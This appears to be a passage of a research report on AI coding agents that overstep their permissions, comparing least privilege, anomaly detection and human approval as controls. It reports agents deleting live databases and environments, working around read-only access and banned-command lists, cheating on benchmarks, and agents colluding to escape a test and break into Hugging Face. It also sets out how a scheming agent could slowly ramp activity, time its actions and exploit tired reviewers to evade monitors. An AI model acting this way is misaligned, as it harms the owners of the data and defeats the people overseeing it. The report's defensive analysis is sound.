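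Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have limited the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so each one is in effect a master key. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that the company offered tokens for a whole account, for one workspace, or for one project and even one environment within it. PocketOS had an account-wide token, and Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's screens made this the easiest kind to create.

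Even the narrower token might not have saved the database. The token limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, but not what it can do there. A token for managing a live service's domains has to work in the live environment, and could still delete the volume unless its permissions exclude deletion. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.

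Railway stored a volume's backups with the volume, so both appeared to have been deleted, and Crane first restored a copy that was three months old. His customers spent a Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the full database, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reported that Railway was reassessing its token permissions. Railway now delays deletions through its programming interface by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions through its website.

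Neither agent's task needed dangerous access. Building an application didn't require write access to live customer records, and fixing a staging credential didn't require the power to delete a live volume. Ordinary least privilege would have stopped both agents, so these incidents are good evidence that organisations fail to apply it. They don't show whether it would stop an agent whose task does need dangerous access.

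### Making the wrong deletion reversible

When a task does need a dangerous permission, an organisation can at least make the damage from misuse reversible. An agent that deletes both the right and the wrong branches in a single command does little harm if a colleague can restore the wrong ones. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes several designs that take this approach. One groups an agent's actions into a transaction that can be undone as a whole, and its developers report that every rollback in their own tests succeeded. Another, YoloFS, holds an agent's file changes until the user accepts them.

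The YoloFS paper reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent products and found that users generally had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions. A waiting area offers a middle option, since the agent can work without interruption and the user can review the result once.

An administrator can reverse damage only if somebody notices it in time. Replit's *Data recovery* offers seven days of history for live databases on its cheaper plan and 28 days on the others. Lemkin and Crane noticed at once because their applications stopped working. A few rows wrongly deleted from a table that nobody opens until the end of the month would be unrecoverable on the seven-day plan. An administrator cannot undo a disclosure, such as an agent posting a password on a public website, even with a backup.

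### Borrowed authority

An agent often inherits its access from the person who starts it, and people tend to have more access than any one task requires. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system in December 2025. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have done the same. It said the interruption affected only one service, which customers use to track their costs, in one of its regions in mainland China.

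Amazon's reply is a version of the view that motive makes no difference. Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have stopped Kiro, or a person who typed the same command, but the reply doesn't show that a person would have typed it. An engineer with the same excessive access might have gone years without choosing to rebuild a live environment from scratch. Permissions that were tolerable for a cautious employee can become dangerous when an agent inherits them unchanged. After the incident, Amazon required a second person to review access to live systems.

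Narrow credentials of its own don't always confine an agent either, because it may be able to ask another system for help. The incident-response agent at Anthropic that WorkOS described got its repair written that way, despite having read-only access. If P(*a*) is what agent *a* may do itself, its effective reach is closer to

R(*a*) = P(*a*) ∪ R(*b*₁) ∪ R(*b*₂) ∪ …

where *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on are the systems that will act on its requests. An administrator who checks only P(*a*) will think the agent is read-only. In Anthropic's case the chain ended at a human reviewer, so the agent's reach included proposing a change to the live system but not making one.

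A confused deputy is a program that lends its authority to a less privileged one. SEAgent, one of the systems in the Balkanization survey, tries to prevent this by tracking how information and requests flow between agents and tools, so that it can judge a request by where it began. That should work equally well against helpful and hostile agents. It also hinders well-meant work, since agents are often connected so that one can do what another cannot. Anthropic's engineers presumably wanted somebody to start on a repair, but they may have wanted to be asked first.

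### How access grows

Permissions that start narrow tend to widen because each refusal or request for approval interrupts somebody's work. Claude Code lets users write allow-rules, which let it run certain shell commands without asking. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created at least one by hand, and that the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

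Many of these rules are far broader than they look. Under a rule that allows any Python command, the agent can run a script that deletes files, reads passwords or starts any other program. Anthropic regards such rules as equivalent in practice to allowing everything. It reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% have a rule for Python or a similar interpreter. Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. The first reading seems more natural, and it would mean that almost everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent unrestricted use of the shell. On the second reading, about a quarter of all users did.

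Besides gaining access through the rules, an agent can gain it when users turn off checks. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some time either switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. It published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had a reason to stress the weakness of the alternative. The figures also measure settings rather than harm, and a user who turns off every check inside a disposable container takes little risk.

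Listing what is forbidden does not work much better. The Balkanization survey cites ShellSieve, which collected 1,709 lists of banned commands from public code and had a language model look for ways around them. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the type of bypass. An overeager agent can get around a list without looking for a bypass. If the list forbids the usual delete command, an agent trying to remove a file may write a short script that does it instead.

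An agent whose job includes granting permissions can also widen access itself. An agent at Anthropic chose a full administrator's role for someone who needed to read billing data. Auto mode's monitor stopped it, but the choice would have left excess access in place for every later user of that role. Permission to grant permissions is perhaps the most dangerous permission a task can require, because any mistake in using it weakens the control that would have contained the next mistake.

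The Cloud Security Alliance survey fits this picture but can't confirm it. Its figures on agents that exceed their intended permissions are self-reported and depend on what respondents took "intended" to mean. They also don't separate agents that broke through a technical limit from agents that used access somebody had carelessly given them. The first problem requires a software repair, while the second requires someone to review permissions and remove those no task needs.

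### The same limits on a schemer

When an agent has only the permissions its task needs, least privilege restricts a scheming agent as much as an overeager one. The two differ in how they would use any excess permissions.

An overeager agent turns to spare access when something blocks its task. The agent at PocketOS went looking for a token because a credential didn't match, and it used the token immediately. If nothing had blocked the task, the token might have sat unused in its file for years. A scheming agent, by contrast, has reasons to collect access that its current task doesn't need. It could copy a token and save it for later, or it could ask for a slightly wider role whenever it has a plausible excuse, so that each request looks reasonable on its own.

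Some forms of least privilege should therefore work better against scheming agents, and others against overeager ones. Credentials that expire when a task ends would be useless to a schemer that saved them for later, but expiry would do little to stop an overeager agent that does its damage within seconds of finding a key. Overeager agents often act on the wrong target, such as the wrong folder, the wrong branch, or the live database instead of the test one. Limits on which resources a credential covers matter more for these agents because a permission can specify the target.

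A schemer can avoid that limit by doing harm through its authorised work. An agent whose job is to write code for a payment system could hide a weakness in that code without touching a file outside its scope. The overeager agent that disabled the login check did something similar, but a reviewer comparing the old code with the new could hardly miss it. A schemer would choose a change that a reviewer was likely to accept.

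Delayed deletion also protects less well against a scheming agent. A 48-hour delay is ample when the deletion breaks an application and its owner reports the problem immediately. An agent that wanted the data gone could choose a table nobody was using, or delete one on the first day of a long holiday, so that nobody would notice in time.

These arguments are about what each agent would have reason to do, and the measurements needed to check them don't exist. OVEREAGER-BENCH and SNARE contain no schemers and don't vary how much access the agents have. SandboxEscapeBench, another test in the Balkanization survey, puts known flaws into containers and finds that capable models can locate and exploit them, but it doesn't measure how often an agent with a hidden goal would try. The survey also found no study that compares access controls with isolation on the same test, let alone on both kinds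 of agent. An administrator can be confident that removing an unused permission helps against either kind, but nobody has yet measured, for either, how much protection remains once the agent has only the dangerous permissions its work requires.

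## Whether anomaly detection notices an agent that is trying to help

Least privilege can't prevent an agent from doing harm with permissions its task needs. Anomaly detection might still catch the agent, because it measures how unusual an action is, regardless of whether the agent had permission. Axelsson wrote in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that the method promises to detect misuses of legitimate access that are hard to write into a policy. Overreach fits that description well, since users rarely list what is off limits.

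There is little evidence that anomaly detection works on well-meaning agents. Researchers have mostly tested it on thieves, saboteurs and hijacked agents. Even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than true ones when harmful sessions are rare.

### How a detector learns what is normal

A detector first needs a subject whose behaviour it can learn, such as one employee, everyone in one role, or one agent. The system in *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) keeps baselines for each user, role, device and context, and compares users with their peers. The detector then turns raw logs into numbers, such as how many files the subject opened, copied or deleted in each session.

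In a simple detector, the baseline is the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number over a period that the security team believes was normal. A new session with the value *x* gets the score

*z* = |*x* − μ| / σ

If an agent deletes 10 files in an average session, with a standard deviation of 4, a session with 30 deletions scores 5. The team then chooses the score above which the detector raises an alert. If the team sets this threshold above 99% of the scores from past normal sessions, about 1% of normal sessions will set off an alert.

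In *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection*, Elbasheer and Akinfaderin (2025) follow the same steps with a more elaborate baseline. They describe each employee's session with 35 features, mostly counts of particular events, and arrange the sessions in order over 501 days. They then train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to reproduce these sessions, using only records from employees who did nothing wrong. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar behaviour, so the size of the error serves as the anomaly score. A separate algorithm decides which errors are large enough to flag.

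In the largest test, the best version of this system caught 173 of 174 malicious employees and wrongly flagged 12 of 210 harmless ones, a false-negative rate of 0.6% and a false-positive rate of 5.7%.

### What the CERT results measure

The employees in that test are fictional and come from the CERT insider threat dataset, which simulates about 500 days of logins, emails, web visits, file transfers and device use at a large organisation. Glasser and Lindauer explain in *Bridging the Gap* (2013) how they generated this kind of data for a US defence research programme and planted threats in it with advice from counter-intelligence experts.

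Jurišić and Tomičić (2026), in *The Cert Dataset Decade*, list the five planted scenarios in version 6.2:

- An employee logs in after hours, uses removable drives and uploads data to WikiLeaks before leaving.
- An employee browses job sites, approaches competitors and steals data on a thumb drive.
- A system administrator steals a supervisor's password with a keylogger and sends an alarming mass email.
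- An employee logs in to another machine, searches it for files and emails them to a home address over three months.
- An employee affected by layoffs uploads documents to Dropbox for personal gain.

All five scenarios are malicious. In none of them does an employee borrow a password because their own access is late, or copy files to a laptop to finish the afternoon's work. The catch rate of more than 99% therefore applies to thieves and saboteurs, and a study that uses only these scenarios can't measure how often a detector misses well-meaning overreach. If some simulated employees did break rules innocently, they would be labeled harmless, and a detector that flagged them would get a worse score.

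Some of what a detector learns from CERT might still apply to agents. An agent that searches another machine for credentials behaves a little like the employee in the fourth scenario, and a count of unusual file accesses could flag both. Other cues, such as browsing job sites or arriving late as job satisfaction falls, would not help because agents don't show them. Glasser and Lindauer warn that their data can at best confirm that a system detects threats consistent with how the data's makers modelled malicious and normal behaviour.

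The published scores probably also overstate how well detectors find malicious people, a problem Jurišić and Tomičić call a "performance bubble". They reviewed 131 studies and found that nearly half used version 4.2 of the CERT dataset, which has 70 insiders among 1,000 users. Less than a quarter used version 6.2, which has 5 among 4,000.

Elbasheer and Akinfaderin tested their system on version 6.2, but with only 120 of its harmless users. It caught all five insiders and raised seven false alarms. At the same rate, the full set of 3,995 harmless users would produce about 230 false alarms, and about 2% of the flagged users would be insiders.

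Detectors also score lower on more varied data. *Dataset and Source Code*, the project page for a simulated dataset called ChimeraLog, reports that existing detectors average an F1 score of 0.99 on CERT but 0.83 on ChimeraLog. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of threats caught with the share of alerts that are correct. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a newer benchmark, reports that CERT has limited behavioural diversity and predates language models.

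Jurišić and Tomičić add that studies rarely report how long a detector takes to raise the alarm. A delay of a day may be acceptable when an employee emails files home over three months, but it would be too long to stop an agent like the one at PocketOS, which deleted a live database in nine seconds.

### Why false alarms outnumber true ones

Let *p* be the share of sessions that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful sessions that a detector catches, and *f* its false-positive rate. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an alert points to a harmful session is

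P(harmful | alert) = *p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 sessions are harmful, and that a detector catches 83% of them and flags 0.4% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 8 true alerts and 40 false ones, so roughly one alert in six is correct. If the false-positive rate is 8.5%, it will raise the same 8 true alerts but about 850 false ones, so about one alert in a hundred is correct. These rates are illustrative and match figures for the monitor in Anthropic's auto mode, which judges single actions and is not an anomaly detector.

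Catching more of the harmful sessions would only slightly increase the share of alerts that are correct. If the detector caught all 10 and still flagged 0.4% of harmless sessions, that share would rise from 17% to about 20%. Halving the false-positive rate to 0.2% instead would raise it to 29%.

Axelsson made this argument about a small computer network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would have to flag no more than about one in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits the usefulness of intrusion detection more than anything else.

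A security team can raise the alert threshold to reduce false alarms, but it then misses more problems. In *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), a monitor for a coding agent raised no false alarms at its strictest setting and caught 11.3% of the runs that failed.

Overreach is more common than scheming, so a larger share of alerts would be true if the detector caught both at the same rate. If 200 of the 10,000 sessions involved overreach and the detector with a 0.4% false-positive rate caught 83% of them, it would raise 166 true alerts and about 39 false ones. But a detector that learns from an agent's past would probably catch less than 83%, because something the agent does in one session out of fifty becomes part of the baseline. When overreach is rarer, the true alerts are hard to find among the false ones.

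Frequent overreach is a realistic worry. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that change more than the user asked for or otherwise cross boundaries, calls such behaviour "pervasive yet silent". To train a detector on its agents' ordinary work, a company would first have to find and remove the same behaviour that the detector is meant to find.

### Whether an agent has regular habits

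A general-purpose agent may translate a manual in the morning and move a database in the afternoon. Its owner may replace its underlying model or rewrite its instructions at any time. It works at all hours, so a login at 3 a.m. is weak evidence of a problem, and it may read a thousand files in a minute during an ordinary search. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) adds that an agent can take different paths given the same request, model and instructions.

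Human habits also change, and *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) describes how analysts who know an organisation have to keep retuning its models of normal behaviour. Agents make this retuning harder because changes in their behaviour can be larger and more frequent. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists legitimate adaptation among the causes of false positives.

A detector can become much less accurate when an agent's tasks change. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors to tell attacked sessions from normal ones and measured them by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector that saw only basic data, such as tool names and response lengths, scored 0.90 on sessions from tasks it had met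 in training but 0.64 on new tasks, because it had largely learned to recognise the tasks.

A detector that instead read the content of the tool calls and their responses did much better on new tasks, at 0.89. Zavrak trained these detectors on labelled attacks, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a baseline of normal behaviour, but a baseline built on tool names and counts would probably have the same weakness.

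The other experiment changed a model instead of a task. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents that talk to simulated customers. When a different language model played the customer, the AUROC of a detector that compared each run's text with past successes fell from 0.81 to 0.55. A second detector, which read the agent's internal activity, did not get worse. Few companies can use that second method on a model they rent, because they see only the model's text and actions.

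A good reply to all this is that many agents do one narrow job. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) argues that developers usually build an agent for a specific use, so its tool calls follow recurring patterns. An email agent that forwards a message and then deletes it, for example, may be covering an attacker's tracks. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) also argues that agents are more predictable than people in some respects, but it offers no measurement and adds that agents may evade detection in more sophisticated ways.

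*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested two narrow agents. One sorted clinic patients by their symptoms, and the other handled purchase requests for a car manufacturer. Even the clinic agent's work varied. For a patient with a sore ankle and psychological distress, it might consult either orthopaedics or psychiatry first. *TraceAegis* dealt with this by breaking each run into short units that stay the same whatever the order. Without that step, the detector's F1 score for the clinic agent fell from 0.97 to 0.76.

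The reply is persuasive for an agent that sorts patients, but less so for coding agents like those that deleted the databases at SaaStr and PocketOS, because a coding agent's work changes with every request.

### What researchers have tested on agents

The results below come from tests on traces, which are records of an agent's tool calls. The last row comes from an earlier test of generic monitoring rules in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026). The rates for Liu and colleagues are calculated from their published precision and recall. The final column shows how many of the 9,990 harmless sessions in the illustration above would be flagged at each false-positive rate.

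| Test | Abnormal runs | Caught | Harmless runs flagged | False alerts in 9,990 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, clinic agent | Crafted requests and tool responses | 96% | 3% | about 330 |
| Liu and colleagues, purchasing agent | Crafted requests and tool responses | 93% | 7% | about 700 |
| Sequeira and colleagues | Planted instructions | 94% | 5% | about 490 |
| Generic rules, cited in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* | Attacks | 70–72% | 29% | about 2,900 |

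None of these tests measures unprompted overreach or deliberate sabotage by the agent. Liu and colleagues created abnormal runs by altering requests and tool responses, sometimes only slightly. They also tried their detector on a working agent at a technology company, where it caught 132 of 140 crafted disturbances.

Sequeira and colleagues exclude ambiguous requests from their scope, such as "pay the bill" when there are several invoices. An agent that paid all of them to be thorough would be overeager, but their results don't show whether the system would stop it.

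Naagarajan and Streif used failures that arose naturally. They built their baseline only from successful runs and set the threshold to flag 10% of successful runs. The detector that read internal activity had an AUROC of 0.79. But only 66 of the 596 failures they checked contained a step that made the goal unreachable. In the rest, the agent gave up or handed the task to a human, so the detector mostly found agents that did too little.

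They score a run by its most unusual step, which would suit overreach because a single bad deletion among two hundred ordinary commands would barely change an average. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) first tried averaging all the steps and found that this hid the abnormal ones.

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) comes closest to testing whether anomaly detection notices a well-meaning agent, because it looked for cheating that nobody had planted. Its tool sorts agents' actions by purpose, then highlights those that are common in one group of runs and rare in others. The groups might be different models on the same tasks or one model on different tasks. A person then decides whether the highlighted actions are misconduct.

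On the Commit0 benchmark, where agents must rewrite deleted code, the tool flagged one model's unusual use of the version history. The model was finding the original code there and copying it. After the maintainers closed the loophole, its score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. In another test, the coding tasks were impossible to pass without cheating, and 1.1% of actions were clear cheating. Reviewers who followed the tool's ranking would reach the first clear case at about the fourth action, compared with the ninety-first if they chose at random.

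Zhong and colleagues also showed a language model an agent's search of the version history on a third benchmark. The model described the search as "a routine investigation step" until they told it what to look for. Comparing groups can therefore expose an action that looks innocent on its own, which is an advantage against agents that break rules to finish a task.

However, the tool is poorly suited to catching the most destructive overreach. It works best when misconduct is common in one group and rare in another. An agent that deletes a live database usually does so once, and a single run may not form a visible cluster. The comparison also weakens when every group misbehaves equally, which could easily happen in a company whose agents are all copies of one model. Zhong and colleagues measured how quickly a reviewer finds the first case, so their results don't show what share of cases the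 tool misses.

### Sudden overreach and slow drift

Some overreach should be easy to detect. The agent at Anthropic that tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods would probably have exceeded any reasonable limit on such commands, and an alert did lead OpenAI staff to misbehaving agents in June 2026. The agent that deleted five files while tidying a folder would not stand out, because five deletions is an ordinary number for a clean-up. The harm came from which file it deleted. These are inferences from single cases, and none of the studies above measured what share of overreach is conspicuous.

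A scheming agent can choose how conspicuous to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector learns a new baseline every week and flags any agent that copies over 50% more files than the week before. A schemer that starts at 10 files a week and copies 40% more each week will reach about 290 after ten weeks without triggering an alert. An overeager agent that decides to back up everything may jump from 10 files to 290 in one afternoon, and the detector will flag it immediately.

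A fixed baseline would catch the slow increase, but it would also raise an alarm whenever the agent's legitimate work grew. Axelsson had already warned that an attacker could train a detector to classify misuse as normal.

The claim that a schemer would stay close to normal behaviour rests mostly on argument and expert opinion. One expert interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called anomaly detection the best available way to find threats nobody has seen before, but warned that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend into legitimate activity. *HBEE* (2026) simulated an AI insider that adapts to avoid notice. Its peers suspected it less than they suspected a random innocent colleague, but its individual behaviour-analytics scores did not change.

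There is some direct evidence that attempts to reduce false alarms can hide deliberate wrongdoing. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring system for teams of agents, passes each anomaly to a second model that classifies it. This removed about 60% of the false positives on average, but the second model also misclassified some deliberate manipulation as hallucination (a language model's accidental false statements).

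## Whether people catch what automatic controls leave to them

When an automatic control can't settle a case, the decision usually falls to a person. Organisations that worry about dishonest employees often require a second person's consent before a large payment, and an approval prompt applies the same idea to an agent. But a good second signatory has no stake in the payment, whereas the person who approves an agent's action usually set the task. They therefore know best what the request meant, but they also have the most reason to say yes because they are waiting for the task to finish.

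### One dangerous command in a routine session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people do this job. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

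According to Anthropic's counts, the testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode's monitor blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers added very little to the monitor. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. They refused about 5% of the commands the monitor allowed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. A command that gets past a language model may often look acceptable to a person too. However, these testers had to answer every prompt, and someone who saw only the few commands a monitor flagged as doubtful might read them more carefully.

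The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests closely after many similar ones, though some of the fall may be because testers who got through 50 prompts clicked faster from the start. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of permission prompts in ordinary work, so by that stage the testers may hardly have been distinguishing dangerous commands from routine ones.

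The testers had none of their own work at stake, so they had less reason to read a prompt than an engineer whose own database is at risk. But the commands were plainly dangerous, while real overreach is often harder to recognise. These differences bias the result in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which matters more. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the post that announced auto mode as the default. Even so, people working on their own systems would have to catch more than six times as many of these commands as the testers did to match the monitor.

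### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use, in the flagged sessions from May and June 2026. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The grading model scored harm from 0, for overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for leaking a company's entire source code. Harm of 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

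These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode has 10,000 sessions, 24 of them with serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 24. If they flag 1,000 sessions in total in auto mode and 380 in manual mode, the harmful share is 2.4% in auto mode and 6.3% in manual mode, although the two are equally safe. This could happen if people used auto mode for longer tasks that set off more false alarms.

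Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so those who follow this advice will have more high-stakes manual sessions. Some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may also never have reached a person for approval, because many users' allow-rules are so broad. The comparison is consistent with the experiment, but it can't show that switching modes would reduce harm for any given user.

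### Independent evidence on approval

People did much better in the most similar independent test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the overreaching actions and 94% of those the tasks required. They could tell the two apart, perhaps because each prompt described the action in plain language and the whole session took only a few minutes.

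For a second group, a model approved 8 routine actions and left the other 10, including all the overreach, to the participant. This group approved 46% of the overreach, so fewer prompts did not make them stricter, possibly because even 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone. A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved 67% of the overreach that these rules sent back to them. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control.

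Surveys of developers suggest that inattention is common in ordinary work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Of the developers who knew of at least one security incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the rest, and a gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a third of those who answered the permission questions said they had become less careful over time. Both studies rely on self-reports, and approving a familiar, low-risk command without much thought can be reasonable.

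User review also fails for reasons other than fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which introduced YoloFS, examined 290 misuse reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do, so even a fully alert reviewer would have difficulty judging it.

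Research also suggests that people scrutinise agents' finished code less as they review more of it. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public projects. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Reviewers in the same projects did not become more lenient towards code written by people. However, the agents' code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure its quality.

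A laboratory study avoided that uncertainty by using planted defects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained an error that the supplied checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these errors, and in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they were confident that the code met the requirements. They caught half of the hidden errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that seeing a failure makes people more careful only briefly.

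### Where to put the reviewer

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. The 97% alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 3% of requests were bad. It is more worrying given that testers in the experiment also approved most of the plainly dangerous commands. Anthropic thinks users reject more plans because they examine them more closely. This is plausible, since a plan comes only once and describes the task in terms closer to the user's own.

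People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, without noticing any danger in it. They also reject plans less often in some other settings. *Waypoint* (2026) cites another coding system whose engineers approved 82% of its plans, and warns that approval doesn't show how carefully anyone read them. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested 248 people with an agent built on the older GPT-3.5 model. When people received a flawed plan they couldn't edit, about 80% or more trusted it. Letting people edit the plans did not reliably improve the results and made several good plans worse.

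Plan review works better for overreach that shows up in the plan than for steps the agent improvises later. If the agent told to "clean up old branches" had first listed the remote branches it meant to delete, the user could have corrected it immediately. A plan would probably not have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent decided to delete the storage volume only after a credential failed. To stop an improvised step, someone has to review it when it comes up, or an automatic control has to block it.

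Some developers watch the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. When a long task slowly drifts off course, watching may be a better use of their attention than approving each step. It would not have helped at PocketOS, where the deletion finished too quickly for anyone to step in.

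Asking people to review every action can let more dangerous ones through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a reviewer who tires to argue that the safest policy sends only some of the risky actions for review. As a rough example using the rates from Anthropic's experiment, suppose an agent attempts 10 dangerous actions in a day. One system sends every action to a reviewer, who soon tires and stops 5% of the dangerous ones, or 0.5 on average. Another sends only 20 actions, including 8 of the dangerous ones, to a fresh reviewer, who stops 17% of those 8, or about 1.4. The second system stops more even though two dangerous actions never reach the reviewer, but more than eight of the ten still get through on average.

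With catch rates this low, a prompt is a poor last defence for anything an organisation must not lose. People are probably more useful for setting the scope at the start and deciding on a few irreversible steps, with automatic limits on the rest. Wu and colleagues found similar preferences among the developers they surveyed, of whom 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. The prompt also has to help the reviewer find the error. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

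### Plausible requests and well-timed ones

An agent's motive could affect what its requests look like and when they arrive. In Salerno and colleagues' study, 67% of respondents said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. This habit should help stop an agent pursuing an unrelated goal, but an overeager agent's requests usually fit the task. In the simulated day, participants who reviewed every action allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight 88% of the time but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time, though the user had authorised neither. Participants may have allowed the call more often because it looked like good service or because it would do less harm if unwanted, and the study can't distinguish these explanations.

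Approvers can correct an overeager agent more easily when they know what they meant by a request, but this knowledge helps much less against a scheming agent that hides a weakness in code they asked for.

A schemer could also wait until people refuse less often. If they refuse 17% of dangerous requests early in a session and 5% after 50 prompts, waiting cuts the agent's risk of refusal by more than two-thirds. An overeager agent acts when it meets an obstacle, which could be at any point. A schemer could also word its explanations to sway the person at the keyboard, who can usually read them, whereas auto mode's monitor never sees them. Even someone who sees a clear warning may let the work continue, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026.

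Nobody has tested these predictions by showing the same reviewers both kinds of request. The dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment came from neither an overeager agent nor a scheming one, so the 13.6% figure doesn't measure how often reviewers catch either. The simulated day contained only well-meant overreach. No one has published a catch rate for engineers reviewing an agent's actions on their own live systems, which is the kind of review Anthropic still recommends when the stakes are high.

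It is also unclear how often an agent gives up on an action after a person refuses it. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several of an agent's requests during a debugging session. After a while the agent stopped asking and carried on working, and the developer couldn't tell whether it had found a permitted approach or a way around the refusals.

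## What the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion showed about each control

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents helped one another get around the limits of a cybersecurity test and took part in breaking into Hugging Face. Both companies published accounts of the incident, and outside researchers read the agents' reasoning, so readers can follow what each control detected and what people did about it.

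The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those 198 are probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for another way to pass. They left notes for one another in an internal store of software packages and reached the internet through the same store. Some then searched Hugging Face for material about the test.

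Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

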